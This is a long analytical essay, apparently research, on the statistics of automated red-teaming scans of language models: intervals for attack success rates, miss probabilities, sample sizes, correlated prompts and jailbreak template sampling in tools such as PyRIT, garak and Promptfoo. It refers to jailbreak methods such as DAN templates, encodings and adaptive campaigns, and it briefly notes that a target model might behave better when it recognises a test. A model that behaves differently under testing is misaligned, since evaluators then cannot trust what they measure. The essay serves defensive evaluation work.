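Later work mostly supports them on single success rates. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for success-or-failure results. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes, advice that counts against garak's default intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also rejects the normal approximation, and treats the choice among Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and a similar method as a matter of preference. In its simulations Wilson's coverage never fell below 89%, although coverage is lower than that in the four-attempt case described above.

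Arawjo does criticise Bowyer and colleagues on a different problem, comparing two models that answered the same questions. For that problem, an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and ran much faster. This doesn't affect the interval for a single scan.

Kaur recommends the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval for red-team tests with no harmful outputs, and it seems the better choice for very small clean scans. After four failed attempts and no successes, Wilson's upper limit is 49%. This excludes a true success rate of 50%, even though a target with that rate would produce four failures 6% of the time. The exact one-sided bound includes 50%. Once a scan has some successes and a few dozen attempts, the Wilson interval is narrower and accurate enough.

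Arawjo goes further in his own software, evalstats, which reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Under that rule, a single PyRIT technique, Promptfoo plugin or AI Red Teaming Agent category would get no interval at its default size. The rule makes sense for software that mainly compares systems, but it could hide useful information about a clean safety scan. The exact bound is valid at any size, and a reader learns more from "0%, upper bound 53%" than from "0%" alone. Many users currently see only the percentage. Arawjo notes that Promptfoo and other tools offer no measure of uncertainty.

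### When the prompt list is the whole population

One objection is that none of these intervals are needed. An opinion poll needs a margin of error because it questions only a sample of voters, whereas a tester who sends all 400 prompts in a fixed benchmark such as HarmBench has used the whole list.

The objection is largely right for what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed list of prompts as the right thing to measure when someone reports performance on a published benchmark or compares two models on the same problems. A repeat of the test would use the same prompts, so differences in their difficulty aren't sampling error.

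Some uncertainty remains even then, because the target's replies vary. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. In his example, the model answers each question once, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from the answers. A tester who cared only about that fixed list of questions could remove the other third, but the interval would still be about 82% of its original width.

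Most people who scan a target care more about generalized accuracy than about the result for one list of prompts. To estimate generalized accuracy, Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". If each of the 400 HarmBench prompts were tried once and all failed, the attack success rate would be 0% for the list, with an upper bound of 0.75% for the super-population.

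The objection has less force against default scans, which don't send the whole list. PyRIT's general-purpose scan draws four of the 400 prompts. Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for a sample that makes up part of a known list, the finite-population correction. It multiplies the standard error by

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

where N is the length of the list. If the tester sends all 400 prompts, the correction is zero and the sampling error disappears. For 200 prompts it is 0.71, which makes the interval 29% narrower. For four prompts it is 0.996, and the interval shrinks by 0.4%.

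The bound for a clean scan hardly changes either. Suppose that each of the 400 prompts either always works or never works. The chance of drawing four that don't work follows the hypergeometric distribution, the binomial's counterpart for draws without replacement. Four failures can't rule out, at the 5% level, that up to 210 of the 400 prompts work, or 52.5%, compared with a binomial bound of 52.7%. The correction would be more useful if 200 prompts were drawn and none worked. At most four of the 400 could then work, or 1.0%, compared with a binomial bound of 1.5%.

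The uncertainty is nearly the same whether the tester wants to know about the fixed list of prompts or the larger population it was drawn from. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) separates the total error into the part that comes from seeing only some of the list and the part that comes from the list being itself a sample. When a scan draws four prompts out of 400, the first part accounts for 99% of the variance. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) proves that the hypergeometric and binomial distributions are compatible, with the hypergeometric applying if the list is taken as given and the binomial if the list is itself a random draw.

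HarmBench's compilers chose their prompts deliberately, though, so the super-population is at best a collection of prompts that similar people might have written. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with that of 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real messages. The messages were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

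## How often a quick scan misses a real weakness

If a target gives in to 10% of attack attempts, a scan of four attempts will find nothing 66% of the time. That figure is the scan's miss probability, the chance that it records no success although the true success rate is above zero. When n attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the scan misses only if every attempt fails:

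miss probability = (1 − p)^n

The calculation here starts from a given p. The upper bound for a clean scan comes from setting the miss probability to 5% in the same expression and solving for p.

| True success rate | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 40 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 67% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 1.5% | under 0.001% |
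| 20% | 41% | 11% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |

For low success rates, the probability of a miss depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes, n × p. By the rule of three, this probability is about 5% when n × p is about three.

Attack success rates of a few percent are realistic. In a 2025 competition to break AI agents, success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. If each attempt in PyRIT's 84-attempt scan had a 1.5% chance of success, the scan would miss the weakness 28% of the time, and a single technique with four attempts would miss it 94% of the time. The competitors were trying hard to break the agents, so a scanner's ready-made prompts would probably succeed less often.

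At a 2025 conference, a Microsoft engineer showed a scan of a GPT-4o application in which none of 160 attacks had succeeded, and called the sample small. A scan of that size would miss a weakness that lets 1% of attacks succeed 20% of the time, but it would almost never miss one with a 5% success rate.

### "Pass if nothing succeeds"

A single undesirable reply is enough for garak to mark a result FAIL. A team that blocks a release after any FAIL therefore passes a target only if no attack succeeds. The table shows how often this rule passes a weak target, but it can also fail an acceptable one.

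Suppose a team can tolerate an attack success rate of 0.1%, and a target passes a scan only if every attempt fails. With four attempts, a target at that rate passes 99.6% of the time, but a target with a 20% rate also passes 41% of the time. With 300 attempts, the target with the 20% rate almost never passes, but the one with the 0.1% rate fails 26% of the time.

The size of the scan therefore sets the safety standard, even if unintentionally. A target with a true attack success rate of 16% has an even chance of passing a scan of four attempts. The rate that gives an even chance of passing falls to 0.8% for 84 attempts and to 0.0009% for the 79,070 requests in NVIDIA's default configuration. Two teams that both require zero successes could be applying standards that differ by a factor of about 18,000.

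Reruns weaken the rule further. Developers often rerun a failed automatic check in case the failure was a glitch. If the true attack success rate is 10% and the team allows two reruns of a four-attempt scan, the target has a 96% chance of passing at least once.

Regular scans can also make a team less likely to miss a weakness. If a weakness appears in 10% of attempts, ten scans of four attempts each will all miss it only 1.5% of the time, the same as one scan of 40. This assumes that the target stays the same and that the team takes a single failure seriously. PyRIT draws a new set of objectives for each scan, so repeated scans can test more of them. Giskard uses a fixed seed to request the same test cases every time, so repeating its scan mostly collects more replies to the same prompts.

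### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether a change made the target safer. Answering that takes far more attempts than finding a flaw, because the success rates before and after the change are both uncertain.

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. By convention, researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* gives a standard formula, from a 1981 textbook by Fleiss, for the number of attempts needed on each side:

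n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and m is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a fall from 10% to 5%, m is 7.5% and

n = (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.05² ≈ 434.3

This rounds up to 435 attempts per side, or 870 in total. A worked example in UC Davis Health's *Two Sample Proportion Test* needs only 165 people per group to detect a rise from 60% to 75%. The figure of 165 matches a more cautious version of the formula, which accounts for successes coming in whole numbers. That version would raise 435 to 474.

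With 84 attempts per side, the power to detect the same fall is about 23%, and with 40 it is about 13%. Even a complete fix would usually go undetected with 40. If the second scan has no successes, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, finds a significant difference only if the first scan had at least six. If the true rate is 10%, a scan of 40 attempts has six or more successes only 21% of the time.

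Sending the same prompts to both versions helps. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, ignores prompts on which both versions had the same outcome and checks whether the remaining changes go mostly in one direction. Five changes are never enough for significance at the usual 5% level, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle authorization, uses 45 paired scenarios in each comparison and marks where too few outcomes changed for any result to be significant. It also gives the smallest difference that each comparison could detect with 80% power, and uses a separate colour for significant differences below that size. Such differences tend to overstate the real ones, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance in a small test.

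Collecting several replies per prompt also makes smaller differences detectable. In a 164-question example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing alone could detect a difference of 8 percentage points, while pairing plus averaging over repeated answers could detect 2 to 4. In an example by Miller, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. These gains depend on giving both versions the same prompts. PyRIT's default scan draws new objectives each time, so running it before and after a change loses the benefit of pairing.

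To show that nothing important changed, a tester has to decide in advance how large a change would matter and then show that the data rule out a change that large. A non-significant difference isn't enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. A developer could run the same comparison on a scanner by scanning an unchanged target twice.

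Larger samples don't correct an unfair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, and more attempts would only make this false difference look more certain. The number of tries matters too. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on one model, a rewriting attack led a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after they changed how many replies each attack could collect and how the rewriting search worked.

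### Three models in a developer's post

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025) used Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent to test a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoors store. The assistant looks up products in a database and passes them to a language model. Fox tried three models and reported attack success rates of 0% for gpt-4o-mini, 2% for llama3.1:8b and 12.5% for hermes3:3b.

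The post doesn't give the number of attempts behind these percentages, but it breaks down the hermes3 result by type of harm: 0 of 16, 5 of 16, 1 of 12 and 1 of 12, for a total of 7 successes in 56 attempts. It gives no breakdown for the other two models. If they were also tested with 56 attempts each, the 2% was probably a single success, since 1 in 56 is 1.8%.

| Model | Reported ASR | Successes, assuming 56 attempts each | 95% range for the true rate |
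|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0% | 0 | Up to 5.2% (exact one-sided bound) |
| llama3.1:8b | 2% | 1 | 0.3% to 9.4% (Wilson) |
| hermes3:3b | 12.5% | 7 (reported) | 6.2% to 24% (Wilson) |

On these counts, the difference between hermes3 and gpt-4o-mini is significant by Fisher's test (p = 0.013). The difference between hermes3 and llama3.1 falls just short of significance (p = 0.06), and the difference between llama3.1 and gpt-4o-mini, one success against none, is too small to distinguish them. The scan therefore supports the claim that hermes3 did worse than gpt-4o-mini in this application, but not a ranking of all three models. The gpt-4o-mini result also reflects both the model and Microsoft's content filter, which blocked many of the attacks.

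Fox also groups the hermes3 results by attack difficulty. The ASR is 8.33% for easy attacks (2 of 24), 12.5% for moderate ones (2 of 16) and 18.75% for difficult ones (3 of 16). The apparent trend depends on one success, because all three rates would be 12.5% if one more easy attack and one fewer difficult attack had succeeded.

The cluster in the self-harm category has better support. If seven successes fell at random among the 56 attempts, some category would get at least five of them about 4% of the time. But the agent sends the same question disguised in several ways, so one or two questions that the model handles badly could account for most of the five. Fox suggests that the model had less training on self-harm, but the results aren't enough to show that.

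For a model with a high ASR, Fox recommends adding safeguards and scanning again. If the second scan makes 56 new attempts, a fall from seven successes would be significant under Fisher's test only if it reached zero. If the second scan reuses the same 56 prompts, a fall from seven to one would also be significant under McNemar's test, provided that six attacks stopped working and no new ones succeeded. Fox recommends a much more comprehensive scan before putting a new model into production.

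### Winners and losers by chance

Scanners often rank results by category or technique. When each category has only a few attempts, some will look good or bad by luck.

Suppose a developer runs 20 Promptfoo plugins with the default five prompts each, and every plugin has a true attack success rate of 10%. On average, about 12 plugins will show 0%, six or seven will show 20%, and one or two will show 40% or more. There is an 82% chance that at least one will show 40% or more. The developer would typically see about a dozen problems that look solved and one or two that look serious, although all 20 are equally serious.

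The next scan will probably seem to confirm that the developer's repairs worked. Even without any repairs, the plugin that did worst has a 59% chance of a clean result next time, because its true failure rate is still only 10%. This is regression to the mean. For the same reason, the plugins that reported 0% will do worse on average, which may look like new damage.

Testing every difference for significance only partly solves the problem. With five prompts each, two plugins differ significantly under Fisher's test only if their counts differ by at least four, so the test will miss most real differences. With larger samples, making many comparisons produces false alarms. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 results each and finds significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for the number of comparisons.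 If all seven models were equally vulnerable, about one pair would still differ significantly by chance, so most of the 14 differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.24% for 21 pairs. Mistral-7B's differences from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, both with p-values below 0.1%, would still be significant. Model rankings on ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks aren't significant after correction.

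### How much a clean result should change a belief

A miss probability is how often a weak target would pass the scan. It doesn't measure how strongly a pass suggests that the target is safe, because a much stronger target might pass only slightly more often. Kaur's paper on red-team evaluations measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses.

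Under one hypothesis, the target is unsafe and gives a harmful reply to a share p of the prompts. Under the other it is acceptable, with a lower harm rate of r × p. Kaur usually sets r at 0.5, so the acceptable target fails half as often. If n independent prompts produce no harmful reply, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the target is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. For a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench and an unsafe rate of 1%, Λ is 0.073, which lowers a prior chance of 50% to about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%. Four clean attempts would hardly change the chance at either rate.

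How small Λ needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. The regulator should approve the release only if Λ is at most 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

At some point the required number exceeds any realistic budget. If the budget is N prompts and the threshold is τ, solving the likelihood ratio for p gives a boundary harm rate:

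p_min = (1 − τ^(1/N)) / (1 − r × τ^(1/N))

Kaur's two theorems show that a fixed list of prompts within the size limit can provide the required evidence above this boundary but not below it, even if every reply is harmless. With Kaur's assumed maximum of 100,000 prompts and the regulator's threshold of 0.01, the boundary is about 0.009%, or one harmful reply in 11,000. The same formula gives a boundary of 10% for the 84 attempts in PyRIT's default scan and 81% for four attempts.

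Kaur also identifies a crossing rate, above which a clean run is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. One failure is 1/r times as likely from the unsafe target, so with r at 0.5 it doubles the odds that the target is unsafe. A clean run outweighs it when Λ falls below 0.5, which happens when p is above

(1 − r^(1/n)) / (1 − r × r^(1/n))

The crossing rate is 0.27% for AdvBench's 520 prompts, 1.6% for 84 attempts and 27% for four. One successful attack proves that a target can fail, but Kaur's hypotheses concern how often it fails, and both allow some failures. If AdvBench produced exactly one harmful reply, the result would still favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven.

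### Eight benchmarks and their power

Kaur applied these calculations to eight sets of test prompts, using their sizes and assumed harm rates. One calculation estimates how often a benchmark would detect that one model's harm rate is half another's. Kaur simulated each comparison 8,000 times and used a one-sided 5% test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and so needs fewer prompts than a two-sided test.

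At an assumed harm rate of 1%, HarmBench's 400 prompts give 18.7% statistical power and AdvBench's 520 give 22.6%. The smallest set, XSTest, gives 14.9% with 250 prompts, and the largest, SafetyBench, gives 59.3% with 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight sets reach 80% power.

A benchmark too small to compare two models reliably can still be useful for testing one. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful response only 0.5% of the time. At that rate, seven of the eight benchmarks would miss the problem less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, AdvBench would miss it 59.4% of the time, and StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, would miss it 73.1% of the time. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks work for common harms but are far too small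 for rare, catastrophic ones, and rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless.

These figures are for complete benchmarks, whereas PyRIT's general-purpose scan uses only four of HarmBench's prompts.

The audit has several limits, most of which Kaur acknowledges. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few measured ones. The benchmarks also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Comparing them on one scale makes sense only because people cite all of them as evidence of safety.

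The calculations also assume that prompts are independent. Real benchmarks contain many variations on the same request, so a quick scan is more likely to miss a weakness than calculated. A clean result is also no evidence about requests unlike those in the benchmark.

The number of clean prompts required also depends heavily on r, which is how often the acceptable target fails relative to the unsafe one. At an unsafe rate of 1%, the regulator needs 459 clean prompts if the acceptable target never fails, 915 if it fails half as often as the unsafe one, and about 4,560 if it fails 90% as often. Choosing between two fixed rates is a simplification, since real targets can have any harm rate.

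The budget of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption, and it could rise if models become cheaper. NVIDIA's auditor already sends nearly that many requests by default, although they are not independent tests of one weakness.

### A few strong attacks or thousands of weak prompts

Kaur's formula can also support an argument for small tests. Suppose we replace the harm rates with the chance that a whole attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe target (q₁) and against an acceptable one (q₀). Each clean run then multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the number of runs and how well the procedure separates unsafe targets from acceptable ones.

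Kaur illustrates this with adaptive campaigns, in which an expert keeps changing the attack in response to the target. The table shows the factor by which a clean result reduces the odds that the target is unsafe, calculated from Kaur's results.

| Test, with no success | q₁ | q₀ | Reduction in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 times |
| 1 campaign that separates well | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
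| 5 campaigns that separate well | 90% | 10% | 59,049 times |
| 5 campaigns that separate poorly | 90% | 85% | 7.6 times |

At these rates, it would take about 4,400 clean fixed prompts to provide as much evidence of robustness as one clean campaign that is good at separating weak systems from robust ones. If an expert sends 100 messages in a campaign, they count as one trial because each message depends on the last reply. A second trial has to start from the beginning with a different operator or random seed.

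An attack with a high success rate can't distinguish unsafe targets from acceptable ones if it breaks nearly all of both. The poorly separating campaign succeeds against unsafe targets as often as the better one, but five clean runs from it provide much less evidence that a target is acceptable. Even an acceptable target would survive all five less than 0.01% of the time.

Passing a target only if no attack succeeds would fail too many acceptable targets. Even in the campaign that separates acceptable from unsafe targets well, an acceptable target has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five runs. The rule would fail a target after one successful attack in five, although that result is 729 times as likely from an acceptable target as from an unsafe one.

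The rates of 90% and 10% are illustrative, not measured. To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A target might also behave better when it recognises a test. If the positive control doesn't, the test would look more sensitive than it is.

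### Old templates against new targets

A quick scan can therefore be strong evidence if it uses a few attacks that distinguish weak models from robust ones, but most default scans rely on fixed text changes or published templates, some of which are years old. An older introduction to garak shows an encoding attack on GPT-3.5 and a test with DAN 11.0, a widely shared jailbreak prompt. A newer version uses GPT-5-nano for the encoding example but keeps the same DAN 11.0 example. Developers have had years to train their models to resist such prompts.

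The test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 described earlier suggests that q₁ is roughly 0.2% at most for fixed disguises against well-defended models, although adaptive attacks could break both models. If q₁ is 0.2% and an acceptable target never fails, 84 clean attempts reduce the odds that the target is breakable by a factor of only 1.18. Someone who put the chance that it was breakable at 50% should lower it to 46%. About 1,100 clean attempts would be needed to provide as much evidence as one clean campaign of the kind that separates breakable targets from acceptable ones well. A default scan of these targets uses a small sample and lacks the strong attacks that could make up for it.

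The same scan can be useful against weakly defended targets. Fox's hermes3 result is an informal positive control. Simple text changes succeeded in 2 of 24 attempts (8.3%). If an acceptable target would fail 1% of the time, 84 clean attempts reduce the odds that a target is as weak as hermes3 by a factor of about 640. But this estimate rests on only two successes, and at the lower end of their Wilson interval the factor is only about three. A clean scan is therefore better evidence that a developer hasn't chosen a model with weak safety training, or forgotten to switch on a filter, than it is that the target would resist a capable attacker.

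PyRIT's malware scan is closer to Kaur's ideal because it relies on adaptive conversations. Four clean conversations could be better evidence than thousands of encoded prompts if the attacking model usually succeeds against unsafe targets and rarely against acceptable ones. Microsoft's documentation gives neither rate, so a user would have to run the scan against both kinds of model to measure them. Successful attacks would also need careful interpretation because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a high ASR under adaptive attack doesn't necessarily describe the risk to ordinary users.

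## How the random choice of objectives and templates changes the result

The calculations so far treat every attempt as a separate draw, but in most scans many attempts share an objective or a template. A tester can calculate how much uncertainty this sharing adds.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose a scan draws a objectives and b templates at random from larger collections, combines them all and sends each prompt r times. The variance of the measured ASR, which is the square of its standard error, is

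Var(ASR) = σ²_O/a + σ²_T/b + σ²_OT/(ab) + σ²_e/(abr)

Here σ²_O measures how much objectives differ in how often they get through, averaged over all the templates in the collection. σ²_T measures how much templates differ, averaged over all objectives. The interaction, σ²_OT, measures how far the success rates of particular combinations depart from the rates expected from the objective and the template separately. For example, a role-play template might work well for a fake news story and never for a computer virus. σ²_e measures how much the outcome varies when the target answers an identical prompt again. The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws behind it, which is only a for objectives but abr for replies.

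The formula comes from generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that grade language learners, and describes it as a way to assess how far a score would carry over to other conditions the researcher would have found equally acceptable.

The invented scan from the start has 4 objectives, 5 templates and 2 repeats. A standard analysis of variance on its 40 results gives estimated variances of 0.023 for objectives, 0.025 for templates, 0.044 for their interaction and 0.050 for repeats. These estimates are very rough because the table is so small. With these values, the formula gives a standard error of 11.9 percentage points around the ASR of 15%, compared with 5.6 points if the 40 attempts had been independent.

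The next table keeps the same four components and changes the size of the scan.

| Objectives | Templates | Repeats | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 11.9 points |
| 4 | 5 | 200 | 4,000 | 11.4 points |
| 4 | 500 | 2 | 4,000 | 7.6 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2 | 4,000 | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2 | 4,000 | 3.3 points |

Adding templates doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few objectives, because b doesn't appear in the term σ²_O/a. With four objectives, that term alone keeps the standard error at 7.6 points or more. Five hundred templates would give a very precise ASR for those four objectives but no information about a fifth. Adding objectives likewise doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few templates, so a scan with 400 objectives and five templates still has a standard error of at least 7.1 points.

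*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found this kind of floor in a real dataset of 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to AI systems' answers. In that data, judges correspond to templates and questions correspond to objectives. On one set of questions, a single judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30. On the other three sets, no number of questions was enough for a single judge to match them. The algebra carries over to safety tests, but the sizes don't, because these benchmarks measure general ability. The panel of judges also included a deliberately weak one.

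Which terms belong in the formula depends on what the tester wants to know. PyRIT's general-purpose scan uses the same 20 techniques every time and draws only its objectives at random. A tester who is interested only in those 20 techniques can leave out σ²_T/b, but one who treats the score as evidence about other techniques has to include it.

### Eighty attempts that count as twelve

A simpler formula covers the case where only the objectives matter. Suppose all templates are equally strong on average and the scan sends each prompt once. The variance then becomes

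Var(ASR) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of attempts, m is the number of attempts per objective and σ² is the variance of a single attempt. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of σ² that comes from differences between objectives. It is 0 if attempts that share an objective are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information.

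Without its baseline, PyRIT's general-purpose scan makes 80 attempts from 4 objectives and 20 techniques. If ρ is 0.3, then

design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

effective sample size = 80/6.7 ≈ 12

Adding techniques would hardly increase the effective sample size. As m grows, it approaches the number of objectives divided by ρ, which is 4/0.3, or about 13. Using a hundred techniques would add 320 attempts but raise the effective sample size only from 12 to 13. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's preferences between AI answers, derives the same limit for a single group of correlated judgments, so beyond a certain target, no number of judgments is enough.

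The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and testers seldom publish the information needed to check it. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading AI models and found that none reported how strongly the results depended on one another.

Two studies outside safety testing have measured how strongly results from the same prompt or rule are correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of advice on industrial maintenance, had about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. This multiplied the variance by about 40 (the design effect) and widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, so three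 leading models that had seemed to differ could no longer be distinguished.

### Why twelve is an approximation

The design effect accounts for only one kind of overlap, but attempts in a scanner share templates as well as objectives. When templates differ in strength, ignoring the shared templates overstates the effective sample size. The full formula gives the invented scan's 40 attempts an effective sample size of about ten.

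The formula also assumes that every objective has the same number of attempts and the same correlation among them, but real data are less regular. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, with 8 to 135 per question. The formula gave an effective sample size of 812, but the spread of results across resamples of the data implied about 1,300.

In some comparisons, a design effect corrects in the wrong direction. If two models receive the same prompts, an unusually easy prompt raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies a design effect only when it compares groups of prompts, not when it compares models.

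Clustered standard errors avoid having to assume a value for ρ, because they estimate the extra uncertainty from the results. Miller recommends them when questions come in related groups. In the invented scan, each objective would have 1.5 successes out of ten if all four were average. The actual counts differ from this by −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and −1.5. The squares of these differences add up to 11, and the clustered standard error is

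√11/40 = 8.3 percentage points

If successes were independent, the differences would tend to be smaller, and the result would be near 5.6. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. Both are capability benchmarks, but scanners also produce groups of related results because they present one objective in many templates.

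Four objectives are too few for this method to work well. It tends to underestimate the standard error, and the usual correction raises the estimate from 8.3 points to 9.6. The multiplier for a 95% interval also rises, from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval becomes 15% plus or minus about 30 points, so the scan can't rule out a true rate of 45%.

A bootstrap can make a similar allowance if it resamples whole objectives, keeping each one's attempts together. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreak methods allowed the same number of messages to the target, resamples harmful requests this way 2,000 times. Its broad conclusions about how the methods compare still hold. For the invented scan, resampling objectives gives an interval of 0% to 30%, while resampling single attempts gives 5% to 28%. Four objectives allow only 35 different resamples, so the limits are coarse.

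Like the normal approximation, both methods fail when no attack succeeds, but a beta-binomial model still works. It draws each objective's success rate from a beta distribution and treats the attempts at that objective as independent. The correlation ρ sets how widely the rates spread. A scan with no successes contains no information about ρ, so the tester has to assume a value or take one from another scan.

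The table applies three treatments to a scan in which all 80 attempts fail.

| Treatment of the 80 attempts | 95% upper bound on the ASR | Chance of missing a 10% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 independent attempts | 3.7% | 0.02% |
| Beta-binomial, 4 objectives, ρ = 0.3 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| 12 independent attempts | 22% | 28% |

Treating the 80 attempts as independent is much too optimistic, but replacing 80 with the effective sample size of 12 overcorrects. The effective sample size is chosen to match the variance of the ASR, which isn't the same as the chance of recording no successes. The scan still tries each objective 20 times, and an objective with even a modest success rate will probably succeed at least once. Kaur says that, in general, an effective sample size can't replace a real count in an exact formula, and advises testers to report the exact interval for the actual number of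 attempts alongside an interval from a model such as the beta-binomial.

### The template lottery

Promptfoo's library has 67 jailbreak templates, and by default each test prompt gets one of them. Suppose five of the 67 always succeed against a certain target and the other 62 never do. A scan that draws a single template misses the weakness with probability

62/67 = 92.5%

A scan that draws ten different templates misses it with probability

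C(62, 10)/C(67, 10) = 43%

It would take 30 of the 67 templates to bring this below 5%.

The result also depends on whether all the prompts share one template. A Promptfoo plugin generates five prompts by default. If all five share one template, the scan reports an ASR of 0% in 92.5% of runs and 100% in the rest. If each prompt gets its own randomly drawn template, the scan reports 0% in 68% of runs, 20% in 27%, and 40% or more in about 5%. The average ASR is 7.5% either way. In the variance formula, σ²_T is divided by the number of prompts only when each prompt gets its own draw.

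The gap between sharing one template and drawing a new one for each prompt grows with the size of the scan. With 100 prompts, a shared template still misses the weakness 92.5% of the time, while fresh draws miss it 0.04% of the time. But fresh draws make a single success harder to interpret. If one of five prompts gets through, the user can't tell whether the template was strong or the objective was badly defended without trying that template on the other four objectives.

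A template that always works is an extreme case. If the five strong templates worked only half the time, five fresh draws would produce no success with any of them in 83% of runs.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and fixed follow-up messages. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Of the 1,000, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

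At those rates, a scan that drew ten such jailbreaks would find no universal one 52% of the time for Grok 4.5 and 83% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both models have many. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, a scan would need about 46 random jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 165 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, the random choice of jailbreaks made no difference on this measure. Finding zero universal jailbreaks in 1,000 puts their share of that pool below 0.3%, so small and large draws would both have found none.

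Counting successful templates can also exaggerate how many separate weaknesses a target has, because some templates are near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the cost of breaking a model. They measure how many building blocks each pair of jailbreaks shares and compute an effective number of distinct successes, so ten small variations on one trick count as little more than one success.

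### What a fixed seed does

A fixed random seed, such as Giskard's, makes a sample repeatable, but it doesn't make the sample representative.

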